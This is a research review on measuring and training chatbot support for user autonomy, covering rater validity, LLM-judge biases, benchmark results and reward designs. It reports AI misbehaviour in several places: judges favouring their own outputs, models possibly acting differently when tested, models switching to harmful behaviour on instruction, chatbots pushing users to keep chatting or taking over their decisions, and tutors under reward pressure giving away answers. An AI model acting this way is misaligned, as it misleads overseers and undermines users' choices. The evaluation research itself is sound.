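Raters can agree with each other (reliability) without measuring what they meant to measure (validity). Two people who counted every "you could" as autonomy support would have a kappa of 1, but both would give full marks to a reply that politely offered three ways to resign and no other option.

Ratings of autonomy support can be checked for validity by asking the people who receive it. Smith (2015) reports in the thesis *The development, validation and implementation of the multidimensional motivational climate observation system* that research on sports coaches had relied almost entirely on athletes' reports, and set out to add ratings by trained observers. A related article, *Development and validation of the multidimensional motivational climate observation system*, gives preliminary evidence that observers using the system agree with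 each other and that their ratings predict athletes' need satisfaction.

In *The relationship between observed and perceived assessments of the coach-created motivational environment*, Smith, Tessier and colleagues filmed 74 youth soccer coaches in England, France, Greece and Spain for observers to rate, and gave questionnaires to the coaches and 882 of their players. The observers', coaches' and players' accounts were only weakly associated. Each still helped predict the players' motivation, so the observers were probably seeing something real that the players did not report.

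*The Relationship between Perceived and Observed Autonomy Support* (2014) reports a similar result in college physical activity classes. Students' scores on the Learning Climate Questionnaire were weakly and non-significantly related to how much autonomy support observers saw. However, one instructor scored lowest on both measures. Observers may therefore be able to identify a very controlling teacher even if they can't rank the others as students would.

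No meta-analysis appears to have pooled the correlations between observed and perceived autonomy support. Mammadov and Schroeder (2023) combined 153 studies with 213,612 participants, but all the studies measured support as students perceived it. In another meta-analysis, Patzak and Zhang (2025) found that the strength of the link between autonomy support and structure depended on how researchers collected their data. So results from questionnaires may not hold for observers' scores.

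Some of the weakness may be noise, because unreliable scores shrink any correlation. The correlation that a study can expect to find is roughly

true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

In the dance project, observed autonomy support had a reliability of 0.41 and the girls' questionnaire had a reliability of 0.94. With that much measurement error, a true correlation of 0.5 between the two would have appeared as about 0.31.

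Girls with the same instructor also disagreed with each other. On a seven-point scale, their ratings of autonomy support had a standard deviation of 1.68, while the instructors' average scores ranged only from 4.32 to 5.53. An observer who gives a whole lesson one score can't account for differences between the girls in it. *Differences Between Teachers’ and Students’ Perceptions of Teachers’ Need-Supportive Practices*, a study of 29 teachers and 581 students in Seoul, found that teachers and students also disagree, and more about autonomy support than about structure.

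The puzzle lessons may be the fairest comparison for a chatbot, since each teacher had one student and a chatbot talks to one person at a time. Observed behaviors were more strongly linked to the student's sense of autonomy in these lessons than in the group settings, but they still left most of the variation unexplained.

Observed autonomy support can even go with bad teaching. In González-Peño and colleagues' lessons, it did not correlate with how engaged the students looked, and it correlated positively with chaotic teaching. Perhaps the observers gave credit for choice to teachers who were just letting students do whatever they liked. The study had only seven teachers, and Jang and colleagues found the expected link with engagement in a much larger study, so the lack of correlation with engagement may not mean much.

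Ratings of the smoking chatbot show the same gap between codes and experience. AutoMISC rated the chatbot as more consistent with motivational interviewing than the good human counsellors. Yet smokers gave its empathy an average of 42 out of 50 on a questionnaire where nurses in another study averaged 46, and rated it lowest on making a plan of action with them. The four-point difference is only suggestive, because the nurses' patients were in a very different situation from people paid to chat online.

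A developer who raises the scores observers give can't assume that users will feel more autonomous. But when users and observers disagree, the users aren't necessarily right, since they may not notice skillful steering.

### What can mislead an LLM judge

A language model that scores replies may favor its own replies. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether precise criteria prevent this. Twelve models wrote answers, then judged their own and each other's against yes-or-no criteria. In two of the tests, a program could determine the correct verdict, for example by checking whether a text contained no commas. The researchers calculated how often each judge wrongly passed answers that failed a criterion. They then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so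 a ratio of 1 would mean no bias.

Most judges favored themselves on programming problems. GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20, although it was also the most accurate judge and made few mistakes. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, while Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.71, so it was harder on itself than on others. The bias shifted some models' HealthBench scores by up to 10 points. No program could determine the right answers on HealthBench, so the researchers used the majority vote of five models, which would hide any bias the five shared.

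Two of the details are a problem for scoring autonomy support. Self-preference was worse for criteria that take points away, and worse for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy. A criterion such as "the reply pressures the user" takes points away and is about communication. Self-preference was also much stronger when judges compared two answers side by side than when they scored one at a time. Preference optimization needs pairs of replies, but a developer can have the judge score each reply alone and then pair a high scorer with a low one.

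Ali and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run their chatbot and to code what it said. They compared AutoMISC's codes with human coders' codes for the chatbot's conversations but not for the human counsellors' sessions, so part of the chatbot's lead over the counsellors could come from GPT-4o favouring its own output.

Reply length is another problem for scoring, and not only when language models do it. In Jha and colleagues' recordings of real sessions, the psychiatrist's median utterance was seven words long, while the three models that stood in for the psychiatrist had medians of between 27 and 46. A longer reply has room for more behaviors that a coder can count. Jha and colleagues point out that "yeah" may be the most natural and helpful thing to say, but it earns no credit under MITI, while an elaborate reflection counts as skill. They made brevity one of five equally weighted parts of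 their ranking, and the models still beat the psychiatrist on most transcripts. The puzzle lessons also suggest that a good judge should not give points for length alone.

Polite wording may be the hardest of these problems to remove because autonomy support partly consists of wording. "You could" is usually less controlling than "you must". But a chatbot trained with a judge that relies on surface wording, as Sharma and colleagues' grading model sometimes did, would learn to end every instruction with "it's entirely up to you".

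### A protocol for scoring transcripts

A sound protocol would begin with a codebook that scores support, control and neglect separately and codes a direct answer according to what the user asked for. Raters should see the earlier conversation, since otherwise they can't tell whether the user wanted a verdict or has already turned down the same advice. They should also be allowed to say that they can't tell. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) describes a system in which two language models code separately, give reasons for each code, discuss their disagreements, and can mark a case as "undecidable". A developer can search the reasons for recurring errors, such as citing a stock phrase as proof of support, without reading them all.

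Before a language model codes the transcripts, two or more trained people should code them separately, without knowing which chatbot wrote them. Jha and colleagues hid the source from their coders, but the psychiatrist who did half of the coding had also written the human therapist's lines in the prepared transcripts and may have recognized them. Raters can then discuss their disagreements and settle on a final code, but the developer has to calculate reliability from the scores they gave before the discussion. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), two experts similarly scored 72 interviews with mathematics teachers separately and then resolved their differences. The researchers used 12 of the interviews to develop their automated coder. Development transcripts should be kept out of the final test, because instructions tuned on a set of transcripts will work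 well on that set.

The sample must contain enough examples of each behavior being scored. If one turn in 100 contains guilt, a developer needs about 5,000 turns to find 50 examples. Adding transcripts with deliberate pressure takes less work, but some of the pressure should be subtle, and the developer should report results for ordinary conversations separately. For each code, the report should give the number of times it occurred, the percent agreement, a chance-corrected figure and the margin of error. One weighted kappa in *Metacognitive Scaffolds*, based on 60 sequences of prompts, was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.58, a range from near-guesswork to fairly good agreement. Using the same statistics each time would also make results easier to compare. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) found that studies of essay marking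 reported agreement in so many ways that direct comparisons were difficult.

An LLM judge would take over most of the scoring only after that. For each code, its scores should agree with each person's about as closely as the people's scores agree with each other. The judge should come from a different model family than the chatbot. A panel of judges from several families is better still, since Pombal and colleagues found that panels reduce self-preference, though they don't remove it. The same researchers found that disagreement between judges helps show which criteria are most open to this bias.

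A developer can check for the other biases by editing replies and scoring them again. The autonomy support score should not rise if the developer pads a reply with harmless sentences or adds "but you know best" to an order. It should fall if the developer removes the only option that lets the user stay in their job, even if the wording is just as polite.

When the judge and the human raters disagree, the humans may be wrong. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) uses a blind test for such cases, in which an independent expert picks the better coding without knowing whether a person or a model produced it. Users' views should count too, so the developer could ask some users after a conversation whether they felt pressured. Raters could then look closely at the transcripts where their scores differ most from the user's answer.

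The developer would also have to repeat the human check after training. A chatbot trained to raise a judge's scores will write replies unlike any the judge has scored before, and the old kappa doesn't measure how well the judge agrees with people on those replies.

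## How autonomy-supportive are current chatbots?

Current chatbots are usually polite and encouraging, but they often take over decisions and work that users could manage themselves. Several research groups have found this pattern since 2025, but only one used a questionnaire from self-determination theory. The others measured related things, such as agency or signs of dependence, and some of their criteria conflict with the theory. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the exact scores.

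### Seven simulated caregivers

Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, had four chatbots each advise seven simulated people who had learned that day that a close relative had dementia. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played all seven caregivers, following instructions that set each one's personality, coping style and sensitivity to pressure. Each conversation ran for at most ten turns per side. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, then read the 28 conversations and filled in TENS-Life, the questionnaire about how a technology affects a person's life. These are the average scores from 1 to 7, with satisfaction of each need (which Fonseca and colleagues call support) before frustration:

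| Chatbot | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness | Words written per word from the caregiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.29 / 1.05 | 5.14 / 1.00 | 5.10 / 1.00 | 1.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.90 / 1.29 | 5.86 / 1.10 | 5.05 / 1.00 | 1.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.90 / 1.10 | 4.38 / 1.14 | 4.52 / 1.00 | 1.84 |
| Mistral Medium | 3.76 / 2.10 | 3.67 / 2.86 | 3.86 / 1.14 | 3.26 |

Mistral Medium came last on every measure. The other three were close on autonomy, with overlapping margins of error, but Claude was clearly ahead of GPT-4.1 on competence.

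TENS-Life is a strange choice for evaluating a single conversation, because its questions only make sense after longer use. A ten-turn conversation can't take up someone's evenings, so low frustration scores were almost guaranteed. The satisfaction scores probably reflect how supportive the chatbot sounded to GPT-5.4.

The intraclass correlation of 0.91 reported in the abstract shows high agreement among a panel of four models about the caregivers' personalities and coping styles, but Fonseca and colleagues used only GPT-5.4 to judge need support. Even for the caregivers' profiles, they estimate the reliability of a single judge at only 0.71, and at 0.49 for the tendency to resist pressure. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as GPT-4.1, though it ranked GPT-4.1 third for need support.

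GPT-5.4 also counted specific behaviors, and these counts are easier to interpret. Mistral Medium jumped to solutions before exploring the caregiver's situation about four times per conversation, compared with once or less for the others. Mistral Medium also claimed to understand the caregiver's feelings, without showing any understanding, almost three times per conversation. All four chatbots rarely took over the caregiver's own tasks.

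All four chatbots wrote long replies, averaging between 276 and 587 words. Fonseca and colleagues worry that people in acute distress can't take in much at once, though long replies are not controlling in themselves. The ratios in the table probably understate the problem. Dividing each chatbot's average reply length by its ratio suggests that the simulated caregivers wrote roughly 150 to 190 words per message, and a real person in shock would probably write far less.

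The chatbots differed in need support, but changes in the caregivers' stress and mood did not differ reliably between chatbots. GPT-5.4 inferred stress and mood from each caregiver's first and last messages. With only seven caregivers, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

### Tests of support for agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on a much larger set of problems in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*. They define agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment, and divide support for it into six dimensions. For each dimension, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and graded the quality of the messages. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 clusters of similar messages and took the most typical message from each cluster. Every model then replied once to each selected message.

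OpenAI's o3 scored each reply by deducting points from 10. In one example, a statistics student asked the chatbot to help them work out why a measure of fit kept falling, without explaining it directly. Claude 3 Haiku explained it anyway and got 0. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked what the measure penalizes, suggested an experiment with random data, and got 10.

The averages below are percentages of the available points:

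| Dimension | What a high-scoring reply does | Average | Notable scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks for missing information before answering | 12.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) 66.9; twelve models under 10 |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Helps on the user's terms, even if their values are unusual | 41.6 | Meta 56.2, xAI 50.2, Anthropic 23.3 |
| Correct Misinformation | Points out a false statement in the user's message | 30.7 | Anthropic 34.8, xAI 34.3, OpenAI 34.0, Meta 25.9, Google 22.2 |
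| Defer Important Decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 38.7 | Anthropic 60.7, Google 42.5, Meta 30.3, xAI 21.4, OpenAI 21.2 |
| Encourage Learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 30.5 | xAI 48.3; other developers 27.7 to 33.1 |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or adviser | 37.2 | Three Claude models around 90 |

The Avoid Value Manipulation tests come closest to measuring autonomy support. The user has to choose between something unusual they care about, such as palindromic numbers, and a conventional benefit, such as money. A chatbot that steers the user toward the money is promoting its own priorities over the user's.

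Encourage Learning relates to the need for competence, and also to the need for autonomy because the user has asked not to be told the answer. Its low average is therefore the most worrying result for autonomy support. The typical reply explained everything and then stated the answer anyway. Ask Clarifying Questions also overlaps with the theory because it resembles asking what a student wants, although its main purpose is to avoid wrong guesses.

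The other three dimensions fit self-determination theory less well. Correct Misinformation is about honesty, which isn't covered by the theory's three needs. In Defer Important Decisions, the user asks the chatbot to decide, gives reasons such as stress, and promises to act on the reply. Under the theory, people can willingly defer to others and still be autonomous, so a frank opinion with reasons might support this user's autonomy better than a refusal. Maintain Social Boundaries may protect people's other relationships, but a cold lecture about emotional dependence could score well on it without supporting the user's need for relatedness.

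Averaging the six dimensions therefore combines scores that reward opposite behaviors. A chatbot that readily pushes back against users will tend to do well when it should correct an error, leave a decision to the user or decline a relationship, but do badly when it should accept unusual values. Anthropic's models roughly fit this pattern. They did best overall and worst on Avoid Value Manipulation, the dimension closest to autonomy.

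To check o3's scoring, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 online workers rate 900 of the replies. Krippendorff's alpha between o3 and the average human score was 0.58, compared with 0.32 between a typical worker and the average of the others. So o3 was closer to the consensus than most workers were, partly because the workers disagreed so much with one another. o3 agreed with people most on Defer Important Decisions (0.72) and least on Encourage Learning (0.29).

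More capable models did not reliably score higher. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 21.0% on Maintain Social Boundaries, far below the older Gemini 2 Flash's 58.3%. OpenAI released o3 and GPT-4.1 within days of each other, but o3 scored 48.8% on Defer Important Decisions and GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta did tend to do better on Avoid Value Manipulation, though. It also had the highest average of the six, which Sturgeon and colleagues suggest may be because supporting agency there largely coincides with following instructions.

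### Advice that depends on the user's rank

An average score can hide differences in how a chatbot treats different people. *Socio-Normative Trustworthiness of LLM Agents* (Ghanbari Haez, 2026) describes tests in which users such as students, patients and employees ask for advice about a conflict between their own judgement and an authority's, between their interests and their obligations, or between competing values. The scoring covers whether the reply favors conforming, asserting oneself or compromising. It also covers commands, expressions of certainty, the number and variety of options, and whether the chatbot asks what the user prefers.

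Models strongly favored compromise, but they pushed users in less powerful roles more toward negotiated deference and gave users in more powerful roles more support for asserting themselves. The three-page summary gives no figures or model names, so the size of the difference is unclear.

Some of the difference could be sensible, because an employee who defies a manager risks more than a manager who overrules an employee. A chatbot can mention that risk and still help the employee do what they want. But if the employee says they have decided to object and the chatbot keeps recommending a compromise, however gently, it is putting its recommendation ahead of their decision. A developer could test for this by giving users in both roles the same stated wish and the same stakes.

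### Results for newer models

Most of the models in these studies are now old. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now have stronger models, but the set includes successors to most of the chatbots that Sturgeon and colleagues and Fonseca and colleagues tested. It doesn't include any models from Meta or Mistral.

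ImpactBench turns 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks into 809 yes-or-no criteria. The benchmarks include HumanAgencyBench and HumaneBench. The principles of HumaneBench, a 2025 test by the group Building Humane Technology, include respecting users' attention, enabling meaningful choices, enhancing human abilities and fostering healthy relationships, according to Built In. The principles overlap with all three needs in self-determination theory, but they also cover honesty and safety.

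For each criterion, a language model wrote three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 then played the user for up to six turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the behavior in question had occurred. Helpful behaviors pass if they appear, and harmful ones pass if they don't. These are the pass rates, in percent, for the groups of criteria closest to need support:

| Group of criteria | Helpful behavior shown | Harmful behavior avoided |
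|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 68.7 | 53.1 |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0 | 43.9 |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9 | 16.3 |
| Social relationships | 67.0 | 53.9 |
| Adapted from HumanAgencyBench | 72.7 | 45.8 |
| Adapted from HumaneBench | 64.4 | 34.0 |

The newer models were therefore still weak at supporting agency and learning. The 72.7% is not evidence that they have improved since HumanAgencyBench, because Archiwaranguprok and colleagues changed the situations, the scoring and the conversation length. The gap between the two columns may also come partly from the method, since a chatbot with six turns has six chances to show a helpful behavior and six to show a harmful one.

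Some of the criteria need more work. One group, about intruding on users' planning, had a 0% pass rate for avoiding harm, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the criteria and the judging before attributing this result to the models. Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample of conversations. The judge's verdicts matched those of the expert majority in 83% of cases, but the experts considered the example conversations an adequate test in only 61% of their assessments.

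The original HumaneBench results are older, but they show how much a model's behavior depends on its instructions. Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane?* describes tests of 14 models on 800 scenarios, although news reports say 15 models were tested. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* reports that many models scored higher when told to put humane principles first. ForkLog reports that 10 of the 15 switched to harmful behavior when told to disregard those principles, but GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not. Even without special instructions, models encouraged users to keep chatting after hours of conversation.

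Smaller changes to a prompt can also affect autonomy support. In HumanAgencyBench, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that consistently asked clarifying questions, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the user's message, even a word limit. An app developer could therefore accidentally remove much of a model's support for autonomy by asking for short answers.

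### What happens as a conversation goes on

A chatbot can start by supporting a user's own thinking and later decide for them. In one ImpactBench conversation, a user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a stable but stagnant job against an offer in another city. Terra suggested a way to compare them and asked about costs and career growth. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." The user questioned the change, and Terra admitted that it had been too certain and went back to the trade-offs.

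Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count this as a failure because the chatbot made the choice for the user. Self-determination theory suggests a milder criticism. The user had asked for a verdict, so giving one was reasonable, but Terra phrased it as a command and expressed more confidence than it had. "I'd turn it down, because you'd see much less of your family" would have answered the question and left the user free to disagree.

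The change is more gradual in longer counselling conversations. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) use "cognitive atrophy" for a pattern in which a model's replies gradually move coping, interpretation and decisions from the user to the model. They took clients' messages from 1,576 real counselling conversations and generated replies with GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.5. Three clinical experts wrote the scoring scheme, and trained graduate students in psychology used it to score a sample of the replies. The average weighted kappa between the students' and experts' scores for the replies was 0.67.

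The overall risk score runs from 0 to 1 and is the simple average of four parts: habits that could create dependence, badly judged empathy, response style, and five yes-or-no warning signs. The five models scored close together, from 0.52 to 0.61 on single messages and from 0.48 to 0.57 in longer conversations. Claude had the lowest score in both settings and GPT the highest. All five models were highly directive and made unfounded assumptions about the user.

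Badawi and Dolatabadi (2026) state in a summary of their study, *When AI helps too much*, that all the models became increasingly directive in longer conversations, but the detailed results are more mixed. The clearest change over ten turns was a shift from open to closed questions, but Llama changed little, and Qwen made fewer recommendations even as it became more directive.

The clients' messages also came from sessions with human counsellors, so no client was reacting to the models. Counselling often moves from exploring a problem to planning what to do, and the clients' messages became less emotionally demanding over time. Some of the extra direction may therefore have been appropriate.

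The models failed to adjust their replies to what clients asked for. All of them used more careful language when clients disclosed something sensitive, but Badawi and colleagues found that the replies changed little when clients asked outright for a solution. A model that is equally directive with someone who wants a plan and someone who wants to talk will frustrate one of them. However, directness worsens a model's risk score even when the client asked for it, so a chatbot that adapted perfectly would still get a worse score with clients who wanted advice.

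### Where the benchmarks agree and clash

The benchmark findings are most consistent about how chatbots fail. The caregivers' chatbots offered solutions too early, the counselling replies were too directive, and HumanAgencyBench and ImpactBench both found models giving answers to people who were supposed to be learning. The low scores for supporting learning should be read with some caution, though, because people find that behavior especially hard to judge. In HumanAgencyBench, o3 and people agreed least about it, and in ImpactBench, experts rating the same conversations disagreed most about it.

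The two benchmarks also count different things as a failure to support learning. The statistics student in HumanAgencyBench asked not to be given the answer, so a chatbot that gave it ignored a clear wish. In an ImpactBench conversation, a university student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a finished thesis statement and outline. Claude first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it supplied both, and then a whole essay that was "ready to paste in". This was bad for the student's competence, but it was what the student wanted. Training a chatbot to refuse such requests would improve its learning score but might make it more controlling.

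The rankings of developers conflict as well. Anthropic's models did best overall in HumanAgencyBench and had the lowest risk in the counselling study, where OpenAI's model had the highest. In ImpactBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna came first and second, though Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at avoiding behavior that encourages emotional dependence. Newer models and different criteria could explain the reversal, but so could the judging. The counselling study used human raters, while ImpactBench's only judge was Luna, one of the models being scored. It is hard to know how much of OpenAI's lead comes from self-preference until models from other companies judge the same conversations.

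GPT-4.1's results depend even more on the test. It scored 3.5% on HumanAgencyBench for leaving important decisions to users, yet GPT-5.4 gave it 4.90 out of 7 for supporting the caregivers' autonomy and almost the lowest possible score for frustrating it. Both results could be right, because the users in HumanAgencyBench demanded a decision whereas the caregivers mostly needed to be heard, and a single autonomy score would hide that difference.

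### What simulated users cannot show

In Fonseca and colleagues' study, language models wrote both sides of the conversation. Autonomy is something a person experiences, and a simulated caregiver feels no pressure when a chatbot sends 500 words of advice. A calmer last message may only mean that the simulated caregiver had started to copy the chatbot's tone.

A script also makes it too easy to know what the user wants. The statistics student asked for guidance rather than the answer, but real students often don't say which they want. A model could do well on the scripted version and still misjudge what most of its users want.

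Failure rates in these tests also don't measure how often chatbots take over in everyday use. ImpactBench's simulated users had instructions to try to make the chatbot fail, and to change tactics if it resisted. Reviewers rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they sampled. Real users can be just as insistent, but most probably aren't. Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, which Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not rule out.

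The longest of these simulated conversations lasted ten turns, too short for a skill to fade or for anyone to become attached. *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, a newsletter post by a developer of HumaneBench, discusses using simulated people to imitate a year of use. Researchers could then compare chatbots over longer periods, but the simulated people would become dependent only as fast as their designers assumed. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* likewise warns that passing a test of agency support does not show that users become more autonomous.

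Finally, most of these tests used models without the memory, instructions and safeguards of a finished product. A companion app that remembers months of conversation and sends a message every morning could be much more controlling than the model it runs on, while a tutoring app that holds back answers could be more supportive. To find out, developers would have to test the product itself with real users, who can report whether they felt pressured.

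## Can a chatbot be trained to support autonomy without side effects?

Researchers have begun to train language models to support autonomy, or something close to it, mostly in counselling, tutoring and programming. The training usually changes the targeted behavior but often makes the model worse at something else, such as keeping a difficult subject open or giving students work to do alone.

### Four ways to add support

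The easiest way to make a chatbot support autonomy is with a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. A developer could tell the chatbot to find out what the user wants before recommending anything. But this doesn't change the model itself, so a different prompt can undo the effect.

The other ways usually involve training:

- Preference pairs. The more supportive reply in each pair counts as the better one. For the user who might leave the accounts department, one reply could ask what they want from a new job and the other could tell them to resign this week.
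- A weighted reward. An LLM judge scores each reply separately for helpfulness and for support, and the developer decides how much each score counts toward the total.
- A constraint. A reply has to meet a minimum standard, such as not pressuring the user, before its other qualities count.

Developers can also apply a constraint after training. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) describes a tutor with a gate that checks, before the student sees a reply, whether the reply is allowed to give away the answer at that point in the lesson.

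### How a weight can reward vagueness

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot with

reward = helpfulness + w × (support − control),

where a judge gives each score from 0 to 1 and w sets how much autonomy support counts. A user asks whether to repair a ten-year-old car or replace it. One reply recommends replacing it and explains the costs, and the other tells the user that only they can decide.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Support | Control | Reward |
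|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 + 0.2w |
| "Only you can decide" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.9w |

If w is 0.5, the clear answer scores higher, at 1.0 to 0.95. If w is 1, the vague answer scores higher, at 1.4 to 1.1. The scores are equal when 0.4 = 0.7w, so once w exceeds about 0.57, training will make vague answers more common.

The developer can prevent this by rejecting any reply that scores below 0.8 for helpfulness, which rules out the vague reply whatever the weight. This depends on accurate helpfulness scores, though, and some judges would give 0.8 to a vague reply if it were long and polite enough.

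The vague reply's support score is also wrong, because the reply is neglectful. A judge that accounted for this might give it 0.2 for support. The reply's reward would then be 0.5 + 0.2w, which can never exceed the clear answer's reward.

The choice of weight matters less if the model can write something better than either reply. A better reply might recommend replacing the car, explain why, and mention what would change the recommendation. If it scored 0.85 for helpfulness, 0.8 for support and 0.05 for control, it would beat the clear answer when w is above about 0.09 and the vague one when w is below about 2.3. But a model can only learn from replies it produces, and early in training it may rarely produce one like this.

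A score that subtracts control from autonomy support can also hide pressure, just as a net score for need satisfaction can hide frustration. A chatbot that guilt-trips the user could still score well by offering more options, unless the developer also set a limit on control.

A fixed weight also does not change as a conversation develops. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the same person may want reassurance at first, then understanding, and later practical guidance. Using one weight throughout would reward too much exploration at the end or too much advice at the beginning.

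### A weighted reward for supportive conversation

Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, tested a reward very similar to the one above. They scored replies from 1 to 5 on four qualities and combined them as

autonomy support − dependency risk − 1.25 × coercion risk + 0.35 × supportiveness.

They used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 2,000 artificial conversations, such as ones in which a user keeps asking for reassurance. After ordinary training on good replies, they tried two ways of using the combined score. In the first, they used it to create preference pairs for further training. In the second, they generated five candidate replies to each message without further training and sent the one with the highest score.

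| System | Autonomy support | Dependency risk | Coercion risk | Supportiveness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.79 | 2.33 | 2.05 | 3.62 | 0.16 |
| Preference pairs | 3.79 | 2.30 | 1.93 | 3.61 | 0.34 |
| Best of five replies | 3.81 | 2.30 | 1.89 | 3.62 | 0.41 |

Both methods raised the combined score, but autonomy support hardly changed. About four-fifths of the gain from choosing among five replies came from lower coercion risk, which had the largest weight in the score. A model can apparently become less pushy without getting better at drawing out what a user wants. This is another reason to report support and control separately.

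There is little evidence that people would notice the difference between the best-of-five replies and ordinary ones. The small models that chose the best reply also graded it, so the method was bound to score well. One human annotator preferred the best-of-five replies in 14 of 24 conversations, which could easily be chance. "Dependency risk" was also judged from the wording of replies, without testing whether users became dependent.

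Counselling researchers have also used rewards that score a model's planning. *MIThinker* (2026) trains a model to write out its reasoning before each reply in motivational interviewing. The reward adds a score for the reasoning's format, a score for whether its counselling strategy and reading of the client match a reference, and another model's rating of how reasonable it is. This training could help a chatbot work out whether someone wants a verdict before it gives one, although good reasoning doesn't guarantee a good reply.

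### What tutors learn when answers are penalized

More evidence about weights and constraints comes from mathematics tutoring, where a program can check whether the student solves the problem. The students in these studies were also language models, so the results are about what tutors learn to do and may not apply to how children learn.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded a tutor according to how often the student could solve the problem after the lesson. They subtracted a penalty if any LLM judge rejected the lesson for giving away the answer or being unhelpful. They also tried a hard rule that gave every rejected lesson the same low score, however well the student did.

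| Penalty | Rise in problems solved (percentage points) | Lessons that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Hard rule | 12.6 | 5.3% |

With larger penalties, tutors generally gave away fewer answers and students improved less, but the pattern is uneven, so a developer can't predict the effect of a small change in the weight. The hard rule looks worse than a penalty of 1.5. However, when the tutors could write private reasoning before speaking, students improved more under the hard rule (20.5 points) than under the penalty (17.0 points).

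Some of the improvement at the top of the table isn't learning, because the student took the test on the same problem with the whole lesson still in view. If the tutor had stated the answer, the student could copy it.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) changed the test to prevent this. The student had to solve a similar but new problem, and could see its own messages from the conversation but not the tutor's. The paper also replaced the penalty with two pass-or-fail checks. If the tutor said something false or gave away the solution, the lesson got a fixed low score.

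Surprisingly, the new test did not stop tutors from giving away solutions. A small tutor trained without the gates still did so in 61% of lessons, compared with 31% for one trained with them. Students did about equally well with both, closing roughly a quarter of the gap between their earlier score and a perfect one. Giving away the solution no longer raised the tutor's score, but it didn't lower it either, so training did not remove the habit. Similarly, rewarding a chatbot for good outcomes may not stop it from taking over users' decisions unless taking over also lowers its score. This comparison used one training run of each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

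Training had side effects on the largest tutor's behavior. Requests that the student justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its teaching moves, while explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. It also stopped assigning independent work, because each training lesson covered one problem and independent practice could never help the student before the test. Encouragement stayed rare, at about 2%, because the reward did not include it. Both gaps matter for need support, since encouragement had the strongest positive correlation with autonomy in the puzzle lessons and independent practice is an obvious way for a student to learn to manage without a tutor.

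Macina and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for using a prompt instead of training. With a plain prompt, their largest trained tutor scored 0.76 out of 1 for avoiding too much help, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.67. When the prompt included the scoring criteria, Claude reached 0.97 and the trained tutor 0.86. Including the criteria gives a model a big advantage in any test, but developers who control the prompt could do the same in normal use. Training matters more when someone else writes the prompt or there is no prompt.

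### When less confrontation means giving in

In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang used preference pairs to train models to respond to clients who argue against the change they came to discuss, a common problem in motivational interviewing. A good counsellor accepts the client's position without dropping the subject. The counsellor can fail by confronting the client, which overrides their autonomy, or by giving in, which abandons the client's goal to keep them comfortable.

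The researchers took 452 moments of this kind from a public collection of counselling demonstrations and kept 142 for testing, on topics that did not appear in training. Each training pair contained a good reply and a failed one. The failed replies were all confrontations in one version of the training and all capitulations in another.

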